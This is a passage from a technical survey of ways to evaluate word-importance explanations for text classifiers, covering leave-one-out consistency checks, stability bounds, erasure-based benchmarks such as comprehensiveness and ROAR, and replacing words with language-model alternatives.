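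Feng and colleagues used the example to diagnose a problem, not to test explanations. They compared it with research on images by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who searched for small changes to a picture that alter the explanation but not the prediction. Later stability tests for text mostly build on the image research. In the closest recent method, from *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli hide some of the features and explain the prediction again, but they do this to measure how features interact.

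We can easily turn the observation into a second-order consistency check. We remove a word with a score near zero, explain the prediction again and see whether the other scores have changed.

### What the check measures

The leave-one-out score of word j is f(x) − f(x without j) before we remove word i, and f(x without i) − f(x without both) afterwards. Subtracting the new score from the old one gives

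old score − new score = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

The drop in word j's score when we remove word i is the pairwise interaction between the two words. It is zero if each word has the same effect with or without the other. If the words depend on each other, the interaction is positive and word j's score falls. If either word can substitute for the other, the interaction is negative and the score rises.

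Swapping i and j doesn't change the formula, so removing "QuickBooks" changes the score of "advertisement" by exactly as much as removing "advertisement" changes the score of "QuickBooks". If "advertisement" lost a large part of its score when "QuickBooks" was removed, "QuickBooks" would lose the same amount when "advertisement" was removed. Its score was already low, so it would become negative. The model would then be less confident with "What company won free due to QuickBooks?" than with "What company won free due to?", even though the second question is no better.

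The formula only works if we explain the same label throughout. If removing a word changes the predicted label, a program might start explaining the new label. With two labels, this reverses the sign of every score and the order of the ranking, even if the words don't interact.

Log-odds are also a better scale than probability for comparing the sizes of scores. Suppose a classifier's logit is −1, plus 3 for each of two words of praise. Removing either word from a review with both lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.881, a score of 0.113. Removing the other word then lowers it from 0.881 to 0.269, a score of 0.612. The second score is more than five times the first, but in log-odds both scores are 3. Comparisons of rankings don't have this problem.

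### A sensible classifier can fail

In the earlier toy example, a review is positive if it contains "brilliant" or "superb", and leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0 when both are present. The table shows one word's score after we remove the other, both for this classifier and for the toy classifier that handles "not good".

| Word removed | Word scored again | Old score | New score | Old minus new |
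|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | "superb" | 0 | 0.684 | −0.684 |
| "good" | "not" | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| "not" | "good" | 0.381 | −0.381 | 0.762 |

Removing "brilliant", which the explanation scored as unimportant, raises the score of "superb" from 0 to 0.684, so the explanation fails the check. It also fails with log-odds, where the score rises from 0 to 4. The classifier and the calculation are both working properly, though. The classifier can reasonably treat either word as enough evidence of a positive review, and the original scores correctly show that removing either one alone makes no difference.

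If an explanation fails this check, its scores depend on which other words are present, though this doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. A reader therefore shouldn't use them to predict what happens when several words are missing.

The last two rows show the symmetry, with "not" and "good" each losing 0.762 when we remove the other word. However, neither word scores close to zero in the full phrase, so the check wouldn't normally remove them.

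### How to run the check

1. Score every word with leave-one-out, preferably in log-odds. Use the original label in all later steps.
2. Choose a few words with scores close to zero. The words with the lowest scores may be a bad choice, because a strongly negative score means that a word counts heavily against the label.
3. Remove one of these words from the original text and score the remaining words again. Put it back before removing the next one, so that each comparison involves only one missing word.
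4. Compare the old and new rankings, for example with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Record the largest change in score as well, because words with scores near zero can swap places without it mattering.
5. Compare the results with a baseline.

We need a baseline because some change in the scores is normal. Leave-one-out gives identical scores each time we run it on the same text and classifier, so we can't get a baseline by repeating it. We can repeat the check with randomly chosen words instead of low-scoring ones, or compare the scores from classifiers trained with different random seeds. If the scores typically differ by 0.2 between seeds on the full text, a shift of 0.1 after removing a word is not very surprising. For methods that use random samples, such as LIME, we should first explain the unchanged text several times and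 measure how much the scores vary.

The check takes little computation for short texts. For a 20-word review, checking five words adds 85 classifier runs to the original 21, and checking every pair adds 190. For a 200-word review, checking five words adds 985 runs, and checking every pair adds 19,900.

### Interaction or damage to the text

An explanation can also fail the check because the removals damaged the text. In the earlier example, the classifier gives "The film was painfully dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and removing "dull" lowers this to 0.40. Suppose that removing only "was" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so "was" looks unimportant, and that removing both words, which leaves "The film painfully", lowers it to 0.80. The score of "dull" then falls from 0.55 to 0.14 once "was" is gone.

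Nearly all of this change comes from the difference between the probabilities for "The film was painfully" (0.40) and "The film painfully" (0.80). It is hard to see how "was" and "dull" could interact in meaning, and the two probabilities could easily be reversed with a different random seed.

To separate the two causes, we can repeat the check with fluent replacements, such as "seemed" for "was" and "long" for "dull", so that all four texts are normal sentences. If the interaction disappears, the damage to the text probably caused it. If it remains, the classifier is more likely to be combining the words. Comparing deletion with mask tokens and trying several seeds also helps, because a real interaction should appear in most of these versions.

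If we replace "brilliant" with another word of praise, the review still contains two reasons for a positive label, and the redundancy stays hidden. A neutral word like "recent" would work better.

Passing the check is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A useless method that scored each word by its length would always pass, because removing one word doesn't change the length of the others. Leave-one-out can also pass when its scores are uninformative. Suppose a review contains three words of praise and any one of them is enough for a positive label. All three score 0, and after we remove one, the other two still score 0. A word gets a high score only once we have removed the other two.

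### Tests that replace words instead of removing them

Most published tests avoid damaged text by swapping words for synonyms. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) bases its test on the idea that two texts should get similar explanations if the model treats them as similar. A program replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most important word, and picks the substitutions that most change the ranking of words by importance. It stops when it reaches a maximum number of replacements or the output has changed by more than a set amount. The result is the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the replacements, averaged over 200 texts per dataset and three training runs.

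For BERT, a form of leave-one-out that replaces one word at a time with a reference value scored between 0.60 and 0.66 on three datasets. Random importance scores got −0.34 on SST-2. Their correlation would normally be about 0, so the search for the worst case presumably made it negative.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, used a similar search but required only that the label stay the same. Replacing one word in each SST-2 text changed the leave-one-out rank of 89 percent of the words. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because moving a single word from last place to first changes every rank. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.64, and on average about three of the five most important words stayed in the top five. The correlation rose to 0.76 when they chose the word to replace at random but still used the most disruptive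 substitute for it.

The table compares the correlations from the two tests for BERT on SST-2. The method in the last row is essentially the gradient shortcut Feng and colleagues used.

| Explanation method | Yin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.48 |

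LIME ranks first in one test and third in the other, while the other three methods rank in the same order in both. Random sampling may explain this, since LIME's scores vary more when it uses fewer samples. In Yin and colleagues' test, LIME's correlation on Yelp reviews was only 0.002, which suggests a lot of noise.

Both tests can also change the text's meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the program changes "fine acting" to "terrific acting". This is stronger praise, so a faithful explanation might well give it a different score. Four postgraduates rated the similarity of the original and altered texts at 2.74 out of 3 when one word had changed, but 2.18 when three had.

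Neither test shows how leave-one-out would do on the second-order consistency check. Both tests look for the worst replacement and start with influential words, while the check removes words that seem not to matter. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that a low stability score could come from either the model or the explanation method. A more stable method can also be less faithful. On SST-2, a method using only the size of each word's gradient scored 0.85 for stability, much higher than leave-one-out, but removing its top-ranked words affected BERT's output less than removing those ranked highest by leave-one-out.

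*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) uses a test closer to the check with fluent replacements. The researchers replaced a random token in each document with text from T5, a language model that can fill gaps. They made five versions of each document and required the detector to give every version the original label. Random replacement tokens were impractical because they caused the detectors to label machine-generated documents as human-written.

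They then compared the scores of the unchanged tokens using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The average was 0.596 for SHAP, 0.394 for LIME and −0.139 for random scores. SHAP scored above 0.8 for two of the three detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that some edits may call for a different explanation even though the label stays the same, so even a faithful method might not get a perfect score.

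LIME scored only 0.136 for agreement between five explanations of the same unchanged document, lower than its score after the edits. Editing a document is unlikely to make LIME more consistent, so we probably can't compare the two figures directly. But the low score shows that LIME's explanations can vary a great deal even when the text hasn't changed.

### Bounds and guarantees

Instead of testing individual texts, we can try to prove a limit on how much the scores can change. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model's output never changes by more than L times the size of a change in its input. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. For leave-one-out with a fixed stand-in for the missing feature, they prove that

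change in the scores ≤ 2√d × L × change in the input

where d is the number of features and both changes are ordinary straight-line distances between lists of numbers.

This bound isn't very informative for most text classifiers. A leave-one-out score based on probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, so two lists of d scores can't be more than 2√d apart, whatever the model. The bound is useful only if L times the change in the input is less than 1, and replacing a word's whole vector is usually not a small change. L also measures the steepest change anywhere in the model, so the bound doesn't get tighter when a particular word barely affects the prediction. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. The theorem applies to inputs of a fixed length, so it covers replacing a word with a stand-in but not deleting it.

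They also found that replacing features with realistic values makes the scores more robust to changes in the model, because only the model's outputs on realistic inputs matter. But it weakens the guarantee for changes in the input, since changing one feature also changes which values are realistic for the others. The same could happen with fluent replacements in text. If we remove "film" from a review, a language model may suggest different replacements for "dull", and the score of "dull" could change for that reason alone.

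Other guarantees concern the prediction instead of the scores. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) hide every feature that an explanation doesn't select. They call the explanation stable if the label stays the same when any small number of hidden features is restored. To prove stability, they average the model's outputs over many randomly masked inputs, which makes the output change more gradually as features are restored. The guarantee applies to the averaged model, which is often less accurate than the original.

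Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead estimate how often the label stays the same when they restore at most r hidden features. Estimating this "stability rate" doesn't require changing the model. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) random samples. For an error of at most 0.1 with 90 percent confidence, this is 150 samples, whatever the length of the text. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognises a loggerhead turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME selected, but switches to "coral reef" when they add three more parts.

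An explanation can have a high stability rate and still fail the second-order consistency check. In the first toy example, "superb" alone is enough for a positive label, and adding "brilliant" doesn't change that label. The stability rate is therefore 1, even though removing "brilliant" from the full review changes the score of "superb" from 0 to 0.684. For text, the method also starts with a fragment of only the selected words, so the classifier's output may be unreliable from the start.

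### Other meanings of consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for several different properties. Schoenegger and colleagues use it for agreement between repeated explanations of the same document, and Yang and colleagues for tests that change the model but not the input.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define it as a relationship between explanations and predictions. If two inputs get the same explanation, they should also get the same label. For example, if a program explains its label for a photograph with "contains a zebra", every other photograph with that explanation should have the same label. For a particular input x, the consistency is the probability that another input x′ has the same label, given that both have the same explanation:

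consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x))

Here f(x) is the label and e(x) is the explanation. The result depends on the inputs the model receives in practice, so it can change on new data.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent in this sense. Its scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. LIME and leave-one-out don't have this property. In the first toy example, leave-one-out gives every word a score of 0 both in a review with "brilliant" and "superb" and in a review with neither, but the classifier labels the first review positive and the second negative.

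Perfect consistency of this kind doesn't help with the second-order check. Removing "brilliant" doubles the Shapley value of "superb" from 0.342 to 0.684.

### Scoring pairs of words

If scores change because words interact, one solution is to include the interactions in the explanation. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, argue that important information is lost when a method gives each input only one score. They test explanation methods on artificial datasets built from logical rules such as AND and OR, where they can work out which inputs are enough to determine the answer. One requirement is that if two inputs contain the same information, at least one should count as relevant. Leave-one-out violates this requirement when it gives both "brilliant" and "superb" a score of 0.

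Pairwise scores make it easier to tell such rules apart. In the first toy example, the interaction is negative because either word is enough. If the classifier needed both words, the interaction would be positive.

Baniecki and colleagues split each word's score into its effect when all the other words are hidden and the influence of each other word on that score. They call these influences meta-attributions. For the Shapley value of "superb", the calculation is

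0.342 = 0.684 − 0.342

"Superb" alone would score 0.684, and the presence of "brilliant" lowers this by 0.342. The leave-one-out score can be broken down the same way, as 0.684 − 0.684 = 0. "Superb" therefore scores 0 because "brilliant" is also present, not because the classifier ignores "superb".

In longer texts, Baniecki and colleagues average each word's influence over all possible subsets of the other words. This can detect redundancy among three or more words, which removing two words at a time may miss. But it relies on texts with many words hidden, so damage to the text is likely to be a bigger problem than when removing only two words.

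Researchers disagree about how to calculate these scores. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines the score of a pair by applying an attribution method twice, first to the prediction and then to the resulting score. The order of the two features doesn't matter, as in the leave-one-out formula. Baniecki and colleagues object that some methods of this kind mix part of the interaction into the scores of individual features. They also think direction can matter. With gradient-based methods, one feature can affect another's score more than the reverse, so a check that uses gradients should test both directions.

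Pairwise explanations are also too long for most people to read, even for a short review. A developer could instead show the usual score for each word and list an interaction between two words only if it is large and still appears when the words are replaced with fluent alternatives rather than deleted.

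## Measuring explanation quality by erasing words

There are no known correct importance scores to check an explanation of a neural classifier against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if we knew what was important to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore usually test an explanation by erasing the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. This test has the same problem as leave-one-out, because its result depends on the classifier's output for damaged texts.

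### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for comparing explanations, define two of the most common tests. If r is the set of words that an explanation selects, then

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the classifier loses confidence without the selected words, and low sufficiency, meaning the classifier stays confident with only those words.

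A deletion curve shows what happens as we remove more and more words, starting with the most important. If p(k) is the probability of the original label after k removals, the area under the curve for a text of n words is

area = Σ [p(k − 1) + p(k)] / 2n, for k from 1 to n

A smaller area is better, because it means that the probability fell early.

Suppose leave-one-out ranks the words of "The film was painfully dull" in the order "dull", "painfully", "film", "was", "The". The table gives invented probabilities for the negative label as we remove the words in this order and in reverse.

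| Words removed | Most important first | Probability | Least important first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The film was painfully dull | 0.95 | The film was painfully dull | 0.95 |
| 1 | The film was painfully | 0.40 | film was painfully dull | 0.95 |
| 2 | The film was | 0.35 | film painfully dull | 0.93 |
| 3 | The was | 0.45 | painfully dull | 0.90 |
| 4 | The | 0.50 | dull | 0.88 |
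| 5 | (empty) | 0.50 | (empty) | 0.50 |

If the explanation selects the top two words, its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 and its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The area under the deletion curve is 0.485, compared with 0.877 for the reverse order. All three results suggest that the explanation is good. But more than half of the 0.485 comes from the part of the curve after the input has been reduced to "The film was", where the remaining words contain no information about the film.

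Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on how many words we select, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Atanasova and colleagues mask from 0 to 100 percent of the tokens in steps of 10, measure the model's performance on a whole dataset at each step, and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

### Tests that repeat the explanation's own operation

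If an explanation selects only one word, and the test erases words the same way leave-one-out does, the explanation's comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score. No other method can therefore score higher than leave-one-out on this test, even if the leave-one-out score mostly reflects damage to the text or depends heavily on the random seed.

When the test erases several words at once, leave-one-out is no longer guaranteed the best score, because it can miss redundant words such as "brilliant" and "superb". LIME may have an advantage here, since it fits its scores to texts with many words missing. DeYoung and colleagues report that it had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On e-SNLI it scored 0.437, compared with 0.180 for a gradient method and 0.081 for random scores. They don't attribute this to the similarity between LIME and the test. LIME may simply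 be a better method, and we can't tell from the test which explanation is right.

We can also search directly for the words that give the best score. Hase and colleagues did this with a method that starts from several random selections and keeps changes that improve the score. It beat the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness and 5.4 on sufficiency, and was the only method that consistently outperformed random search with the same amount of computation. These selections are the best explanations if we define a good explanation by its score, but then the score isn't independent evidence of their quality.

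Hase and colleagues argue that their objection to unusual inputs applies equally to these tests. The tests often remove far more words than leave-one-out does, sometimes leaving a single word of a 20-word review. Comparing the results with those for randomly selected words only partly corrects for this damage. The results also depend on how a test fills the gaps. Pham and colleagues found that two versions of the deletion test ranked the same two explanation methods in opposite orders.

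### High scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a high score can mean little. They altered BERT classifiers to behave differently on partial texts while keeping their predictions and explanations on full texts essentially the same. For explanations based on attention weights, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score on full reviews stayed at 92.4.

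Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is the classifier's confidence with only the selected words minus its confidence without them, so it can't exceed 1. On film reviews, this difference averaged 0.14 with the original classifier and 0.78 with the altered one. Randomly selected words had a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the altered classifier, higher than LIME's 0.38 with the original.

This result shows that the scores can depend almost entirely on behaviour that users never encounter. A developer who selects classifiers for high comprehensiveness could reward odd responses to fragments without noticing. However, Hsia and colleagues changed the classifiers deliberately, so their result doesn't show that scores in ordinary comparisons are equally inflated.

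They also tested EVAL-X, which uses a separate model to predict the correct label from the selected words. Developers train this model on randomly masked texts, so the fragments resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues gave it ten-word explanations produced using nothing from the original classifier except its predicted label. The model still chose the correct label 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for the original classifier on full reviews. Training on fragments therefore wasn't enough to ensure that a high score reflected the classifier's reasons.

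### Removing words and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They developed it for images, but it works in a similar way for text:

1. Train a classifier and calculate importance scores for every example in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring inputs in every example, such as the top 10 percent, with an uninformative value.
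3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat this for larger percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen inputs.

Erasing the words that a good explanation method ranks as most important should reduce accuracy more than erasing random words does. A new classifier trained on examples with erased words can learn that the replacement value is uninformative.

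Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent without retraining, but only to 63.53 percent when they retrained the model on the altered images. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information. They also found that several popular explanation methods did no better than random selection at identifying important pixels.

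In another test, they created data with 16 features, only four of which helped predict the label, and deliberately ranked those four last. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining the model, which made the ranking look reasonable. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all the useless features, 75 percent of the total.

But the retrained classifier is a different model from the one we want to explain. Suppose the original classifier relies only on "brilliant", and most reviews containing "brilliant" also contain "superb". A faithful explanation selects "brilliant". After we remove "brilliant" from the whole dataset, the new classifier can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate, so the explanation gets a poor ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy could stay the same either because the removed inputs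 were unimportant or because other inputs contain the same information.

### Calculating the scores again after each removal

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address redundancy with a recursive version of ROAR. They mask the 10 percent of tokens with the highest importance scores, retrain the classifier and use it to recalculate the scores. They repeat this, masking another 10 percent each time, until every token is masked. In the example above, "superb" should get a high score once "brilliant" is masked, so the next round can mask it too. They mask tokens instead of deleting them because a text's length can be a clue to its label.

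On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, recursive ROAR gave the same result as removing the four useful features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse. Removing 10 percent at a time can still leave redundant words behind, but removing one token at a time would usually require too much retraining.

To summarise the results in one number, Madsen and colleagues use

score = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with every token masked)

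The curves show the model's performance as more tokens are masked. A score of 100 percent means the first removal eliminated everything useful, and a score of 0 or less means the explanation was no better than random selection. The table gives some of the results for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa. The last dataset, bAbI-3, contains artificial questions about short stories.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
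|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients had the best score for RoBERTa on SNLI but did worse than random selection for the LSTM on the same dataset. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, and that developers need to test methods on their own model and task. They didn't test leave-one-out. Their results are averaged over five training runs and describe a type of model rather than one trained classifier. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this limitation by using the recursive procedure without retraining, on models already trained with masked texts.

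Masking can also reveal the label. If an explanation correctly identifies "bad" as evidence that a review is negative, the researchers mask the word in negative reviews, but it may remain in positive ones. The retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

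Blurring an explanation's importance scores before running ROAR can also give it an undeservedly good result. Song, Cha and Seo tested this on images in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026). Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74.

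The shape of the removed area seems to explain much of this. After Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained model was still right 71 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 28 percent when they removed a single rectangle of the same size. Blurring groups the high scores together, so the test removes larger patches. A text explanation that selects whole phrases could have a similar advantage over one that selects scattered words, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

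Song and colleagues also prove that less informative explanations can get a better ROAR score. In their example, only the first of two features predicts the label, and the original explanations highlight the first or the second depending on the model. Always highlighting the first feature instead improves the ROAR score, but the explanations then contain no information about the model.

### Tests that don't erase words

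Comparing importance scores with words that people have highlighted avoids damaged texts, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights agreed with the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 compared with 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 compared with 0.129). Neither result shows which method is more faithful.

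Another approach is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) does this for all the weights at once, for one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the top layer down. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend much on what the model learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to a BERT sentiment classifier. The median similarity between the Integrated Gradients explanations before and after randomization was close to zero. Integrated Gradients had failed the test on images because it multiplies the gradients by the input, which leaves the outlines of objects visible whatever the weights are.

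This test can reject a method but can't show that its scores are accurate. Leave-one-out should pass almost automatically, because its scores are differences between the model's outputs, and random weights change those outputs. It would pass even if every score came from damage to the text. The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. A method that had failed the original test passed on these images.

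When researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, they know which tokens an explanation should rank highest, and they don't have to change the text during the test. Bastings and colleagues added new tokens to film reviews and online comments and let the tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut: a single token, two tokens that must appear together, and two tokens whose order determines the label. They then measured how many of the planted tokens were at the top of the explanation's ranking, and how far down a reader would have to go to find them all.

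They also checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new texts containing the planted tokens, their accuracy was at least 99.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for classifiers trained only on the original data. Some popular versions of the explanation methods still failed to find even simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small choices, such as whether to explain the logit or the probability, could also have a large effect.

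Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and three gradient-based methods, but not leave-one-out. Leave-one-out might do well on these shortcuts, because removing any necessary token breaks the rule. None of the three shortcuts includes two words that can substitute for each other, so we couldn't learn from a good result how the method handles redundancy.

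## Replacing a word with likely alternatives instead of erasing it

We can replace a word with others that fit the context and average the classifier's outputs on the resulting sentences. Most of these sentences should be closer to normal text than sentences with words erased. Two groups proposed this for text classifiers in 2020, but a later comparison found no evidence that it works better than deleting one word at a time.

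### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, score each word as follows:

1. Replace the word with a mask token and run a masked language model (they use BERT), which gives a probability for every token that could fill the gap.
2. Put each likely token in the gap and run the classifier on the completed sentence.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each one by the probability from step 1.
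4. Convert the original probability and the average to log-odds, and subtract the second from the first.

As a formula,

score of word i = log₂ odds(f(y | x)) − log₂ odds(m)

m = Σ p(w | x without i) × f(y | x with w in place of i)

where the sum runs over the candidate tokens w. The unit is the bit, and a score of one bit means that the original word doubles the odds of the label.

In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, a drop of 2.5 bits in log-odds, which makes the comma look important. The comma scores only about 0.07 bits when it is replaced with likely alternatives instead. BERT gives the comma itself a 0.978 probability of filling the gap, compared with 0.009 for "a" and 0.002 for "not". The classifier's outputs with these three tokens are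 0.979, 0.977 and 0.457, and their average, weighted by BERT's probabilities, is 0.978.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and trying all of them in every gap would take too long. Kim and colleagues use only those with a probability above 0.00001 and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves 791 candidates per gap on average, and the resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. Explaining a 20-token review still takes about 15,800 classifier runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Raising the threshold to 0.001 reduces the candidates to 33 per gap and the correlation to 0.993.

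Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization with two versions of leave-one-out, which replace words with the padding token or the unknown token. They used a deletion curve in which BERT replaces the top-ranked words, up to 20 percent of the text. On 700 SST-2 sentences, the average area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.528 for the padding token and 0.517 for the unknown token. Input marginalization also gave lower scores to words that human annotators had labelled neutral, averaging 0.053 compared with 0.175 for the padding token. These lower scores make the explanations more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful.

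The scores also depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on SST-2 to predict missing words, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider this an improvement because neither word expresses sentiment. But the classifier was the same in both cases, so the change gives no new information about how it uses these words.

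### Sampling the replacements

Harbecke and Alt (2020) propose nearly the same method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They draw 100 replacements per word from BERT instead of going through a list of candidates, and they subtract the average probability without converting to log-odds. With 100 samples, the standard error of the average is at most 0.05, so small differences between scores may be noise.

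The motivating example is a classifier that treats broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. Erasing almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then lower the probability of the positive label, while erasing words from a negative review might change nothing. Replacing "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure" avoids this problem because the sentence stays grammatical.

The choice of replacement can greatly change the classifier's output. A RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" negative. The new method gave "forced" a high score, but deletion and the gradient methods did not. Some of BERT's replacements for it, such as "warm" and "beautiful", lowered the probability of the negative label to below 0.001, while others, such as "cold" and "old", left it at about 1. Harbecke and Alt therefore suggest also reporting the standard deviation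 of the outputs, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to the word in that position.

Comparing a word with its likely alternatives can give a negative word a positive score. Harbecke's (2021) master's thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, gives the example "good film, but very glum", which the classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.98. "Glum" got a positive score, meaning that it supported the positive label. BERT's most common replacement, "bad", made up 26 of the 100 samples and lowered the probability to 0.003. The score is correct as a comparison, because the positive label is more probable with "glum" than with "bad". But a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "glum" as praise.

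Harbecke and Alt compared the scores from replacing each word with the scores from deleting it. The average correlation was 0.60 on MNLI and 0.52 on SST-2, so replacing words changes the explanations considerably. These correlations can't show which explanations are better.

### When grammar is the task

The correlation was only 0.25 on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. On this task, deleting a word can change the correct label. For example, deleting "genius" from "This teacher is a genius" makes the sentence unacceptable, so a good classifier should change its prediction. The resulting high score for "genius" is appropriate because the classifier's job is to detect broken grammar.

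Replacing words causes a different problem on this task. A language model gives much higher probability to words that make a sentence grammatical, so its replacements often repair an unacceptable sentence but rarely break an acceptable one. Harbecke tested this on sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9. The average word score was 0.275 in the 165 unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in the 678 acceptable ones. For example, BERT could repair "John paid me against the book" by replacing "against" with "for" or "paid" with "pushed". In the acceptable sentence "This teacher is a genius", no word scored above 0.056. Deletion, by contrast, gave higher scores in acceptable sentences.

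Harbecke concludes that the language model doesn't approximate the data well in this case, because the real dataset contains many unacceptable sentences. The scores are still useful if we keep this in mind. In another test, he used pairs of sentences whose acceptability depends on how the verb can be used, such as "david edited the chapter" and "the chapter edited". In the unacceptable sentences, verbs scored 0.400 on average, compared with 0.115 for all words. In the acceptable sentences, the averages were 0.096 for verbs and 0.043 for all words.

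### The limit on predictable words

The main objection to these methods is that they give low scores to words that are easy to predict. Let q be the probability that the language model gives the original word. Putting that word back in the gap reproduces the original text, so it contributes q × f(x) to the average. If a is the average output for all the other candidates, then

score in probability = f(x) − [q × f(x) + (1 − q) × a] = (1 − q) × [f(x) − a]

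The difference f(x) − a is at most 1, so the score is at most 1 − q. Pham and colleagues give the example "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", in which BERT predicts "stepping" with probability q = 0.9793. The word's score is therefore at most 0.0207, however much the classifier relies on it.

BERT's first guess was the original token 49 percent of the time on SST, 59 percent on e-SNLI and 65 percent on MultiRC. When the guess was right, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits a typical score to less than 0.2.

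Input marginalization uses log-odds, where the limit can be much looser. The average can't be lower than q × f(x), so the largest possible score for "stepping" depends on how confident the classifier was to begin with:

| Original probability | Lowest possible average | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8814 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.9695 | 1.64 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.9783 | 4.47 bits |
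| 0.9999 | 0.9792 | 7.73 bits |

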